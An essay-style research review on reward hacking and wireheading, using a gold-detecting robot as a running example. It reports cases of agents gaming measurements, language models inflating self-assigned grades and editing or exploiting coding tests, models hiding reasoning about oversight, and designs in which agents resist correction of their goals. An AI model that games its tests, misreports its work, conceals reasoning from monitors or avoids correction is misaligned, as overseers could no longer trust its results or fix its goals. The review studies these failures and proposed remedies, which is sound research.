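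These results count against the idea that training leaves agents indifferent to the process that rewards them, but they don't show that the models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense. A model that breaks its promise still finishes the coding task, so it isn't choosing reward instead of the task. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. A gold robot might likewise collect readings during training because it knew the designer would otherwise alter it, and stop once training ended.

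Later training can make this reasoning less visible. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than two earlier checkpoints, and a commenter suggested that safety training was the reason. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the share of answers with reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by release in a test about falsifying records, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task. They could not yet tell whether the large drop meant that the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing it down. The second explanation is plausible, because Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

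## Experiments in which agents satisfied the measurement and missed the task

When experimenters record an agent's reward and its success at the task separately, they can see how much the two differ. An agent with a high reward and little success may have exploited an error in the measurement, as the gold robot does at the pyrite bed, or interfered with the measurement, as the robot does when it holds a coil to the detector.

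### Early cases

Eurisko also failed in a simpler way than through the rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. Lenat used to leave the program running overnight to make discoveries and, in an account that Yampolskiy quotes, often found it "dead" in the morning. Eurisko had changed its own rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making productive discoveries. It could then meet its goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Lenat had not planned this, but Eurisko was able to interfere with its measurement because it could rewrite the rules it was judged by. Lenat responded by keeping the scoring code separate from the code that Eurisko could modify.

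In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots from human judgements. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the agent's reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one robot hand, meant to grasp an object, hovered between the object and the camera instead, which nobody had planned. The case is hard to classify because the measurement was a person's opinion of a flat picture, and the hand's position made that picture misleading. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, but gave no figures for how often the hand had fooled them.

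The same method failed in another way when the researchers collected feedback only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys. It exploited an error in the reward network without altering the network. Christiano and colleagues explain that the network had captured only part of the true reward, because it was never trained on feedback about the agent's later behaviour.

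Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases by April 2020 (*Specification gaming*, 2020). One agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. It turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a bug in the simulator made possible. Both agents exploited unintended errors. The collection can't show how common these failures are, because people send in the agents that went wrong.

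In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed a small world designed to let a robot interfere with the camera monitoring it. The robot pushes six blocks around a grid of 35 squares with a hole in one corner. The designer wants exactly one block in the hole, and the camera watches the bottom row and ends the run once it sees a block go in. The robot can get reward for every block, so it gains by blocking the camera's view with one block and then pushing in several others. The reward is accurate, since each of those blocks does go into the hole, but the robot has disabled the limit on how much reward it can collect. Even a simple learner that can't predict consequences could in principle find this trick by trial and error. After about 30,000 actions in one version of the world, a neural network that learned estimates much like the gold robot's seemed to start by pushing a block into the bottom row, but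 it was hard to tell what it had learned.

### Grid worlds with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small worlds built to measure such failures. Each world has a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that scores what the designers want. Two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score in worlds where the two differed. The researchers had expected this, since neither agent had a mechanism for handling a score it never observed. They acknowledge that the test can seem unfair to the agent, but argue that designers will face the same situation in practice.

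In one of these worlds, the agent's task is to water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket to change its observations so that every tomato appears watered. The designers deliberately included this way to interfere with the measurement, which is comparable to using the coil to set off the gold detector.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grid worlds into text and let four language models play them without any further training. In the tomato world, they got these average scores over 100 episodes:

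| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The highest possible scores are roughly 55 for visible reward and 15 for the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But GPT-5-mini got only about a quarter of the available visible reward, so it wasn't making full use of the bucket. The prompts also left out the goal and the reward, to avoid hinting at safe behaviour. A model that hadn't worked out that the task was to water tomatoes could have used the bucket for reasons unrelated to reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct showed no gap, but it also got only a third of the possible hidden score.

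Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether leaving out the goal mattered in another environment, a boat race. The boat gets reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 without instructions and 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told. They conclude that the missing goal is not the main problem. But stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so leaving it out had a large effect.

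An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a world that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that can shut it down for an item to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning in four of the worlds, though not the tomato world. In the boat race, the two largest models learned to move back and forth over a single arrow tile. Their visible reward rose to about 22, while their hidden score ended near zero. Before training, the models had scored badly on both measures, with no such gap. They exploited an error in the reward and did not tamper with the measurement. Full laps would have earned a visible reward of about 50, but the models found the back-and-forth trick immediately and never tried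 a full lap, so training had no lap to reinforce. In another world, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the same kind of outcome.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that resembles the gold robot more closely. The robot is in a grid of 25 cells with four pieces of dirt and a disposal bin, and the designer wants the dirt in the bin. The robot can carry the dirt to the bin one piece at a time, or it can put a rug over the dirt. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. The count starts at 20 and reaches 24 if no dirt is visible.

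Before any training, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt got the full sensor reading of 24 every time but delivered nothing to the bin. The policy that carried dirt to the bin got an average reading of 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces. The readings were nearly equal, but covering a piece takes only one action, while delivering it takes a whole trip.

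The robot then trained for 500 episodes of 40 steps each. Its reward was the change in the sensor's count, plus a small bonus for moving towards dirt or, when it was carrying some, towards the bin. Under the final policy, the sensor read 23, and the robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Covering dirt, like coating stones with gold dust, gives a working sensor false evidence. The robot could also raise the count by picking up a piece and never delivering it, because the sensor observes only the floor.

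Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's grip at the end. The increase in the sensor's count is therefore

increase in the count = pieces delivered + pieces covered + pieces still carried

Osei trained a second robot with a penalty of 2 for each piece in the last two groups. This robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, again with a sensor reading of 23. But half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest delivery, so the penalty may not fully explain the improvement. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot moved back towards its old behaviour. Applying the penalty also required knowing when the robot had covered dirt, which the cheap sensor could not detect.

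The first robot's reading rose from 20 to 23, an increase of 3, but Osei's check of the equation gives an increase of only 2. This discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, since there are no deliveries in either version. Osei trained and tested the robots on a single fixed layout, so the experiment doesn't show how either would behave in another room.

### Models that grade their own work

A cleaning robot at least has to find the rug. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a model could raise its reward by writing a higher number. The experiment used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* compares three conditions:

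| Condition | Model grades its own answer | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts and differ only in whether the grade counts toward the model's reward. Models grade themselves in both conditions, so if the grades are higher in Selfgrade, the reward must be responsible.

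Training ran for 500 rounds, reusing the same 100 examples. In each round, the algorithm compared the reward with a running average of earlier rewards. If that average is 0.6 and the model writes a poor summary and grades it 1, the difference of 0.4 makes both the poor summary and the high grade more likely next time. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, the difference is close to zero and the model learns little.

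On summaries, the self-grading Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its outside score was about 0.05. In the Control condition, where the reward was the outside score, it reached about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average outside score, was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews in the Selfgrade condition.

Control over the reward can explain only about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation, because models in the Honest condition also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, although they gained nothing by it. Some of that 0.55 may come from the outside score rather than overconfidence. Summaries were scored with ROUGE, which measures how far the wording overlaps with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can get a low score. In the other two tasks, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the Honest condition was near zero or negative.

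The study suggests that models inflate their grades most when a task is ambiguous. More simply, the difference between the tasks may depend more on how well the models did them than on how tempting the high grade was. Grades can't exceed 1, so a model that gets 80% of film reviews right can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.20, while a model with an outside score of 0.05 on summaries can inflate its average by up to 0.95.

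Mistral kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. The study suggests this is because capable models may treat the task and the grade as two rewards that add up. But accuracy earned no reward in the Selfgrade condition, so it seems more likely that the model could already do the arithmetic and that training did not push it to stop answering correctly.

This was the most direct kind of interference, and the researchers built it into the experiment. They describe grade inflation as a structurally simple form of wireheading and say that larger models might resist it or exploit it more subtly.

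### A reset button for a reward with a ceiling

A self-grading model can give itself the full reward in every round, so dishonest grading is its best strategy. A designer might try to avoid this by capping the reward from tampering at a small fixed total, in the hope that the agent would soon go back to work. *Satisfied, Not Solving* tested this idea by rewarding an agent for relieving needs that grow over time, roughly like hunger.

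The agent in *Satisfied, Not Solving* moves through a small grid, where it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal quickly earns almost 1. The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need h lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. Together they form a drive

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

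and the agent's extra reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. If D rises, the extra reward is negative. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't go below zero, so the extra rewards can never add up to more than 0.75 in an episode.

The researcher then gave the agent another action, which sets all three needs to zero. Using it the first time earns a reward of about 0.75. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and the agent uses the action again seven steps later, each need has reached about 0.044 and the second use earns about 0.006. That only makes up for the reward the agent lost while the needs were growing, so repeating the action brings no net gain. In the best routes the study examined on 200 sample layouts, the agent used the action once or twice and still solved the task, earning at least 1.46 in total. If it doesn't reach the goal, it can't earn more than 0.75 in an episode.

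Nevertheless, agents with the reset action learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Each run used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, for two million training steps. In a second task, where the agent had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

The agents' choices stayed close to random, so "learned to tamper" is too simple a description of what went wrong. A random agent would press the reset button on about 14% of its steps, and in two of the four settings the trained agents pressed it less often than that. They picked up the key in at least 73% of episodes but opened the door in at most 17%. Their needs stayed low throughout, and their total return was about 0.7, less than half the return they could have achieved.

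According to the study's explanation, even an agent acting at random presses the button often enough to collect nearly all of the 0.75, and these small, frequent rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The study did not test this explanation, but some of the records fit it. Of the 77 failed runs in which the agent reached the goal at least once, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse, so in most of them the agent never learned it at all.

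In one setting of the key-and-door task, a small charge for each press was enough to bring the task back:

| Charge per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, and agents with the extra reward but no reset button solved it in all 20. When the button let agents give themselves the extra reward, they did worse than agents with only the goal reward.

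Some agents without the button instead farmed the key, repeatedly picking it up for reward. Farming was more common when the needs grew faster. No agent farmed when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Farming exploits a fault in the reward without interfering with how it is measured. It was a bad strategy even by that reward, because the other two needs kept growing while the agent farmed. In the second task, agents tried farming early in training, but almost all gave it up.

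The study recorded its predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of its 23 hypotheses were not supported. One of these was that a charge of 0.1 would leave only about 3 of 20 runs solving the task. Reporting these failures makes the main result more credible, but that result comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout. The button was also always within reach, again by the experimenter's choice.

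The result means that capping the gold robot's daily reward might not be enough. With a cap, holding the coil to the detector all day would no longer earn more reward than digging, but a robot that got most of its permitted reward from the coil might never learn to dig properly.

### Language models that can reach their tests

Language models that write programs usually get their reward from automatic tests. A model can sometimes pass the tests with a wrong answer or change the tests themselves.

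*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies wrong answers that a checker accepts. A small model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so a model that copied the hint passed. Over 20 rounds of training, the checker's reward rose while the share of fully correct answers fell. The checker worked as the experimenters had built it, and the model never altered it. The experimenters had shown the model examples of copying before this training, so it didn't have to discover the trick.

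*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) is the forerunner of the work on altered tests. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving*, it found that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards can go on to tamper with their own reward. This suggests that a gold robot that gets used to exploiting its detector's errors, such as by collecting pyrite, could be more likely to interfere with the detector later.

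Later experiments often give the model direct access to its evaluator. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) lets the model write to the environment that tests its solutions. The model can therefore corrupt the evaluator so that it returns high scores whether or not the solutions are correct, though the prompts don't ask it to. The researchers chose this setup to make reward hacking easy to observe, and they don't claim that real coding systems work this way. They note that blocking access to the tests would generally be simpler than the remedy they study, which changes the model's internal workings.

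Access also made the difference in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where a model has to write an arithmetic expression in one file and the program that checks it is in another. During one set of training runs, the prompt ended with a sentence promising that the test would pass perfectly if the model did "this" without errors. Two Qwen models exploited the loophole in nearly 100% of cases. When the experimenters removed the sentence after training, the exploitation almost disappeared. They concluded that the behaviour depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalised. That is encouraging, but a test without the sentence would have given almost no sign of what the models had learned to do.

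*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating by models that other developers have already trained. It alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests, which makes every pass a case of cheating. The leading models of the time cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more often. This is good evidence that such behaviour isn't limited to small models trained to show it. But the rates probably overstate how often the same models cheat on ordinary work, because the altered tasks leave no honest way to pass. A pass alone also doesn't show whether the model exploited a weakness in the tests or altered them.

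Outside deliberate tests of this kind, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that had misbehaved during a security evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### From simulation to a physical robot

In most of these studies, the experimenters built in an opportunity to fail by supplying the bucket, the rug, the reset button, the self-assigned grade or the editable tests. Such experiments can show what an agent does when a shortcut is available, but not how often ordinary designs contain one. Nobody planned Eurisko's idle nights, the hovering hand, the upside-down Lego block, the endless Pong volleys or the behaviour that METR described. These cases show that designers do overlook shortcuts, though most of the reports describe single incidents and give no rate.

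All of these agents, including the hand, acted in software. Interfering with the measurement usually took a single action. Covering dirt was one of the cleaning robot's six actions, and resetting the needs was one of another agent's seven. The gold robot would need many moves to reach its wiring and could break something while trying. It would also learn far more slowly. The two million steps each agent took in the key-and-door task would take a physical robot about 23 days without a break at one action per second, and the comparison with and without the reset button needed 160 such runs.

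The cleaning robot also received an exact description of every cell in its grid, including which ones had dirt under a rug. The gold robot has only its camera, and it may not notice what made a reading possible.

In some ways, simulation makes tampering look harder than it would be in the real world. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent in a sealed simulator can't affect the specification of its task, but in the real world that specification always has a physical form, such as a program on a computer or a preference in somebody's head. The agents described here could tamper only in ways their programs allowed. A physical robot could also bump a connector loose, leave dust on a sensor or drain the counter's battery, even if no experimenter had listed these among its actions. None of the experiments measured how long a real machine would take to come across such a way of tampering,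 or how often a real detector would reward it for doing so.

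## Giving the robot a goal about gold itself

A physical robot could interfere with its detector in more ways than a designer could list, so several researchers have tried to remove its reason for interfering. If the robot can predict the results of its actions, the designer could have it choose the plan it expects to bring in the most gold, rather than the plan it expects to produce the most detector readings.

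### The chess robot and its win counter

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, tells it to make the register as large as possible, it does better by running a small program that keeps adding to the register than by playing chess. Omohundro compares this to the rat pressing its lever. If the utility function instead scores games actually won, the robot can predict that adding to the register won't win any games.

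The gold robot can make the same comparison. Suppose it has a ten-hour shift and could spend the first hour attaching a scrap of gold foil over the detector's window. The detector would then respond once a minute, whatever the robot did next.

| Plan | Predicted readings | Predicted nuggets |
|---|---|---|
| Dig at the seam for ten hours | 29.4 | 30 |
| Cover the detector, then stand idle | 540 | 0 |
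| Cover the detector, then dig for nine hours | 540 | 27 |

A robot that scores plans by readings covers the detector with foil, while one that scores them by nuggets digs for all ten hours. The second robot also knows that the foil would bring 540 readings, but its score doesn't count them. The designer didn't have to forbid the foil or even think of it. The robot rejects the coil and the rewritten counter for the same reason, as long as it correctly predicts that they bring no gold.

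The score has to be based on what the robot predicts now, not on what it will believe later, because a robot that aimed to believe its bin was full could do so by corrupting its own memory. Reducing Suffering's *How likely is wireheading* argues that agents with goals about the outside world can fake their signals too, though clever ones may often see that this would set back their current goals. The essay describes its argument as speculative.

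### Scoring histories and scoring models

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a formal design of this kind, called observation-utility maximisation. The agent applies its own utility function to the whole history of its actions and observations, rather than maximising a reward that arrives from outside. Because the history includes actions, the same reading could score 1 after the robot lifts a lump to the window and 0 after it covers the window with foil.

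Everitt and Hutter point out that a suitable function of this kind exists whenever some fixed sequence of actions reliably does the task, since the function could reward only an agent that follows that sequence. In one of their grid worlds, the sequence is one step up, one step right, and then stopping. But a designer who knew the right sequence could just program it. For the gold robot, the designer would have to work out which actions make a reading misleading, which brings back the problem of listing every trick.

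Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, avoids the list by having the agent first learn a model of its environment and then apply the utility function to the model. He illustrates the idea with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are and not about whether he can see them. Since the model is uncertain, the agent averages over the hidden states it considers possible:

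u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is one possible course of hidden events.

For the gold robot, z includes whether each lump is gold. In ground with equal numbers of nuggets and pyrite pieces, a lump that sets off the original detector is about 77% likely to be gold, so it counts for 0.77 of a nugget. If the robot fills a 100-lump bin only with lumps that set off the detector, it expects about 77 nuggets. With foil over the window, it can't sort the lumps, so it expects only 50. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the detector working, even if covering it would take no time.

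Hibbard's two worked examples depend on the same loss of information. In the simpler one, a hidden yes-or-no value stays fixed for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent scores 1 on each step where it has correctly predicted the value. If it watches the value, it can be sure of three steps in four and has to guess the other, for an average of 0.875. If it instead sets its own observations to whatever it likes, much like an agent with a delusion box, it has to guess on every step and averages 0.5.

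In the other example, the agent has to infer a value it never sees directly from two others it can see. The values follow a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. After 100 steps without looking, the chance that nothing has disturbed the cycle is only about 37%, so the agent does better if it keeps looking.

Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. As an exception, he notes that further observations are worthless to an agent that has perfectly learned a fully predictable environment. A gold robot with a perfect map of every nugget would have no reason to protect its detector or to cover it.

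### Judging changes by the present goal

Hibbard proves that, under some assumptions, a robot that rejects the foil today won't change its own goal and accept the foil tomorrow. The agent scores every proposed new version of itself by its present utility function. A new version could score higher only if it at some point chose an action that this function rates above the present version's choice, but the present version already chooses the highest-rated action available. The proof assumes that nothing outside the agent can read or alter its program, that the discount factor stays constant, and that the agent changes itself only if the new version scores strictly higher.

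Omohundro lists a few odd exceptions. An agent might delete part of a utility function that takes up too much storage, or give itself a desire for revenge even when revenge would harm it, and show others this desire to deter them.

By the same reasoning, the gold robot would resist a designer who tried to correct a mistake in its idea of gold. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the similar example of a chess robot, which would resist anyone who tried to add checkers to its utility function because it would then play less chess.

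Everitt and Hutter apply the principle to agents whose reward comes from a program that can change. They suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to come across the problem, while designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code. His solution was to have the agent evaluate its plans with the reward function it has at the moment of planning. Write Rₖ for the reward function at step k and sₖ for the state at that step. An ordinary planner at step k maximises

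Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + …

and Schmidhuber's planner maximises

Rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + …

Suppose the gold robot could spend an hour rewriting its counting program so that each reading adds 100, and then dig for nine hours. The ordinary planner expects a reward of about 2,646 from this plan, compared with 29.4 from digging for all ten hours. Schmidhuber's planner uses the old program to evaluate the same plan and gets 26.5, less than digging for all ten hours, so it leaves the program alone. But if the old program counts readings, the foil still scores 540. Judging plans by the present reward function protects that function but not the detector, so the robot also needs a reward function that applies to gold in its model. Everitt and Hutter conclude that a designer can combine these two approaches.

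They also found a way to reduce the resistance to correction. In a new version of their grid world, the reward function at first wrongly rewards collecting rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the function to reward collecting diamonds. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. Another agent judges plans the same way but assumes when planning that its present function will always guide it. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds.

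Accepting correction has two drawbacks. The agent won't protect its reward function from accidents, and it may undo its own work, for example by carrying rocks to the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. The guarantee also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that could win people's trust by showing them a changed reward function would have a reason to change it, much as in Omohundro's example of revenge.

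### Finding gold in the robot's model

All these designs assume that the robot's model contains something that matches gold and that the utility function refers to it. *Universal agents and utility functions* says that a designer can "just define" a utility function about patterns in the environment, but calls this the really hard part.

Hibbard's utility functions start as specifications, such as a text description or a set of images, which the agent later matches to parts of its learned model. In his example with a value the agent never sees, the specification is the variable that the agent can't observe. He accepts that a model might contain no variable that fits the specification, or several. The agent may then fail, or keep learning in the hope of finding a match. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, but his examples have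 at most three hidden variables, and he leaves the matching to other research.

A robot may also not learn to represent gold at all. Everitt and Hutter note that a model trained to predict observations needs to keep track of the task only if some possible observation would reveal how the task is going. If none of the robot's sensors ever responds differently to gold and tinted pyrite, the model can predict every observation perfectly without distinguishing the two.

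Even a model that represents gold may change how it does so. Suppose the model describes each lump with a pair of numbers, and (0.9, 0.1) means that the lump is 90% likely to be gold. After further training, the same pair might mean that the lump is 90% likely to be pyrite. A reward function based on the first number would then reward pyrite. Everitt and Hutter add that an agent that foresees this may try to keep its model from changing, which for the gold robot would mean refusing to learn.

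Hibbard considers wrong models a more basic danger than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, even though he has no motive to deceive himself.

### Fake apricots and hidden variables

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on an AI safety reference site, illustrates the problem with a designer who wants an apricot on a plate. The agent receives a camera image, and it gets a reward whenever a person watching sees an apricot there and presses a button. The agent could put a cheap fake on the plate, seize the button, change how button presses reach it, or take over the reward channel. The article treats all four as one failure, because the agent learned to want a particular input rather than the state of the world the designer wanted.

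The article proposes a toy problem for testing solutions, and notes that nobody has tried it. Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is the designer's goal. For the gold robot, E₁ could be 1 when the lump in the gripper is gold, E₂ could be the amount of mud on the lump, and E₃ could be the current in a coil beside the detector. In training, the designer limits the robot's arm so that it can't reach the coil, which keeps E₃ at 0 and makes the reward equal E₁. Later the designer removes the limit, and the robot can also get reward by switching on the coil, which is quicker than digging.

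Arbital predicts that current training methods would produce an agent that first learns to make E₁ true and then switches to the easier source of reward. To count as a solution, an agent must get better at finding gold as its abilities grow. Avoiding the coil is not enough, because an agent that stopped learning after the first phase would also avoid it.

The test must also leave every sensor open to interference. Suppose the robot's world included a scale that it could never fool, and the robot kept collecting real gold after it could reach the coil. It might only have learned to pursue the reading on the scale, and the method would then fail wherever a robot could fool the scale.

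One approach in the article is causal identification. The agent first watches without interfering, while an algorithm works out which hidden cause of the agent's inputs the designer means. The agent then pursues that cause, even after it becomes able to break the link between the cause and its inputs. Statisticians have standard methods for reasoning about hidden causes, but the detector's reading has many causes, and the algorithm has to pick the right one. Gold alters the field in front of the detector, the field drives a current in the circuit, and the current produces the reading. While the agent is only watching, these all occur together. If the algorithm chooses the current, the coil will satisfy the robot's goal. The algorithm could also choose a cause too far back, such as a geologist who puts nuggets in the robot's way.

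The other approach is to train the agent not to tamper. The designer repeatedly gives it new powers, each with an easy new way to fake the reward, and uses a second signal to show it when a reward was fake. The designer then turns that signal off, adds more powers and checks whether the agent avoids the new ways to fake the reward. This resembles the proposal to cancel rewards from pyrite, and Cohen's reply applies again, because an agent could learn to pursue readings that nobody cancels.

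Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, comments in the article that the second approach is much closer to something researchers could try with existing tools. But he thinks it may teach the agent only to avoid interfering in one particular way itself. If somebody else tampered with the button, he would have more hope for an agent that had identified the right cause. At best, he adds, an agent trained not to tamper would learn to identify the cause as a way of solving its problem.

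### Atomic number 79 and the labelled tray

A designer can't simply tell the robot that gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons. A chemist can use that definition to settle whether any given lump is gold, but the robot can't see protons. Unless its model already contains chemical elements that the designer can find and point to, the robot has to learn from labelled samples which lumps are gold.

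Suppose the designer saves time by labeling 500 nuggets and 320 pieces of pyrite with the improved detector, which responds to 98% of nuggets and 5% of pyrite. On average, it labels 490 nuggets and 16 pieces of pyrite "gold", so only about 3% of those labels are wrong. But all 16 mislabeled pieces have the coppery tint, and only about 20 of the 320 pieces of pyrite have it. A robot that can see the tint will learn that a tinted lump has an 80% chance of being gold.

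It then predicts 8 pieces of gold an hour from gathering tinted pyrite and 2.94 from the seam. The simple learner preferred tinted pyrite because of the same numbers, and they recur here because the detector's errors are now in the robot's concept of gold instead of its reward. This robot would refuse the foil and might protect its detector from damage, but it would still fill the bin with pyrite. With a goal about the world, a false reading has no value to the robot if its model identifies the reading as false, but this model classifies tinted pyrite as gold, just as the detector does.

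A cleverer robot might notice that the tinted pieces weigh the same as other pyrite and suspect that the labels are wrong. It can suspect this only if its design allows for mistaken labels. If the labels define the goal, "dense yellow lumps and tinted light ones" fits them better than "gold" does. The robot would also treat a corrected set of labels as an attempt to change its goal, because after the correction it would collect 2.94 pieces an hour of what it now counts as gold, down from 8.

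### Treating reward as evidence

Alternatively, the robot can treat labels and rewards as evidence about a goal it doesn't fully know, an approach Dewey also proposed. His value learner assigns a probability to each of a collection of possible utility functions, based on what it has done and seen, and chooses actions by their probability-weighted average score. *Value learners and wireheading* argues that such an agent can't wirehead in the traditional sense, because the rule that updates its probabilities is an abstract part of its definition, not a physical device it could tamper with.

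But the rule still takes its evidence from the agent's sensors, and Everitt and Hutter's paper on value reinforcement learning shows how an agent can exploit this. Their agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. It uses B to predict the reward r that its sensor will report in a state s. C gives a probability to each utility function u that the designer might have, which lets the agent predict what an accurate sensor would report. After seeing a reward of r, the agent rules out every function in C that doesn't assign s a value of r. Its estimate of the state's value is then also r, so without further restrictions it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises reward.

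In their chess example, the agent sees a two-thirds chance that the designer values a loss at −1 and a one-third chance that the designer values it at +1. A neutral position has a value of 0 in both cases. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. Only the second case fits that report, so the agent expects to conclude that the designer likes losing. It therefore gives the plan a value of 1, having chosen the goal that is easier to satisfy.

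Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that could result and for every possible reward,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

In the state where the agent has lost and fixed its sensor, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 100% and C gives it one-third, so the constraint rules the plan out. For the actions that remain, the observed reward drops out of the calculation, and the value of an action a becomes

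V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

with the sum taken over states and utility functions. Losing on purpose then has a value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, which is worse than a neutral position.

The constraint guarantees that the agent never expects an action to shift its beliefs about the goal in a particular direction. The agent can still learn from what it observes, just as someone checking the fridge for milk should change their belief about whether there is any when they see it, but not when they decide to look. Everitt and Hutter adapted one of the principles of Stuart Armstrong, whose *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) had examined agents that influence which values they learn.

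They tested the design in a model with ten possible utility functions and 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent inferred its beliefs about the goal from two states that the experimenters knew to be honest, and under most settings the constraint allowed it to choose only honest states. This confirms that the algebra works, but only in a small test where the agent acted once and could go directly to any state. The constraint can also permit a state with a faulty sensor. In the neutral chess position, for example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes because both utility functions assign that position a value of 0.

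A more serious problem is that the gold detector responds to pyrite without any interference, whereas Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. After a single false positive, C would rule out every utility function that gives that piece of pyrite no value, including the designer's own. Although the constraint removes the motive to tamper, the robot could still learn that the designer wants pyrite.

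### Learning from what people do

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the robot infers what a person wants from their behaviour. The two share one goal, but only the person knows it at the start. The robot doesn't try to maximise any signal, so the design looks safe from wireheading. Everitt and Hutter agree that such an agent can't tamper with its reward function, since that function is whatever the person wants. Under some assumptions, the robot's only reason to influence the person's behaviour is to learn more from it. That could still lead to harm if the robot decided to interrogate the geologist by force.

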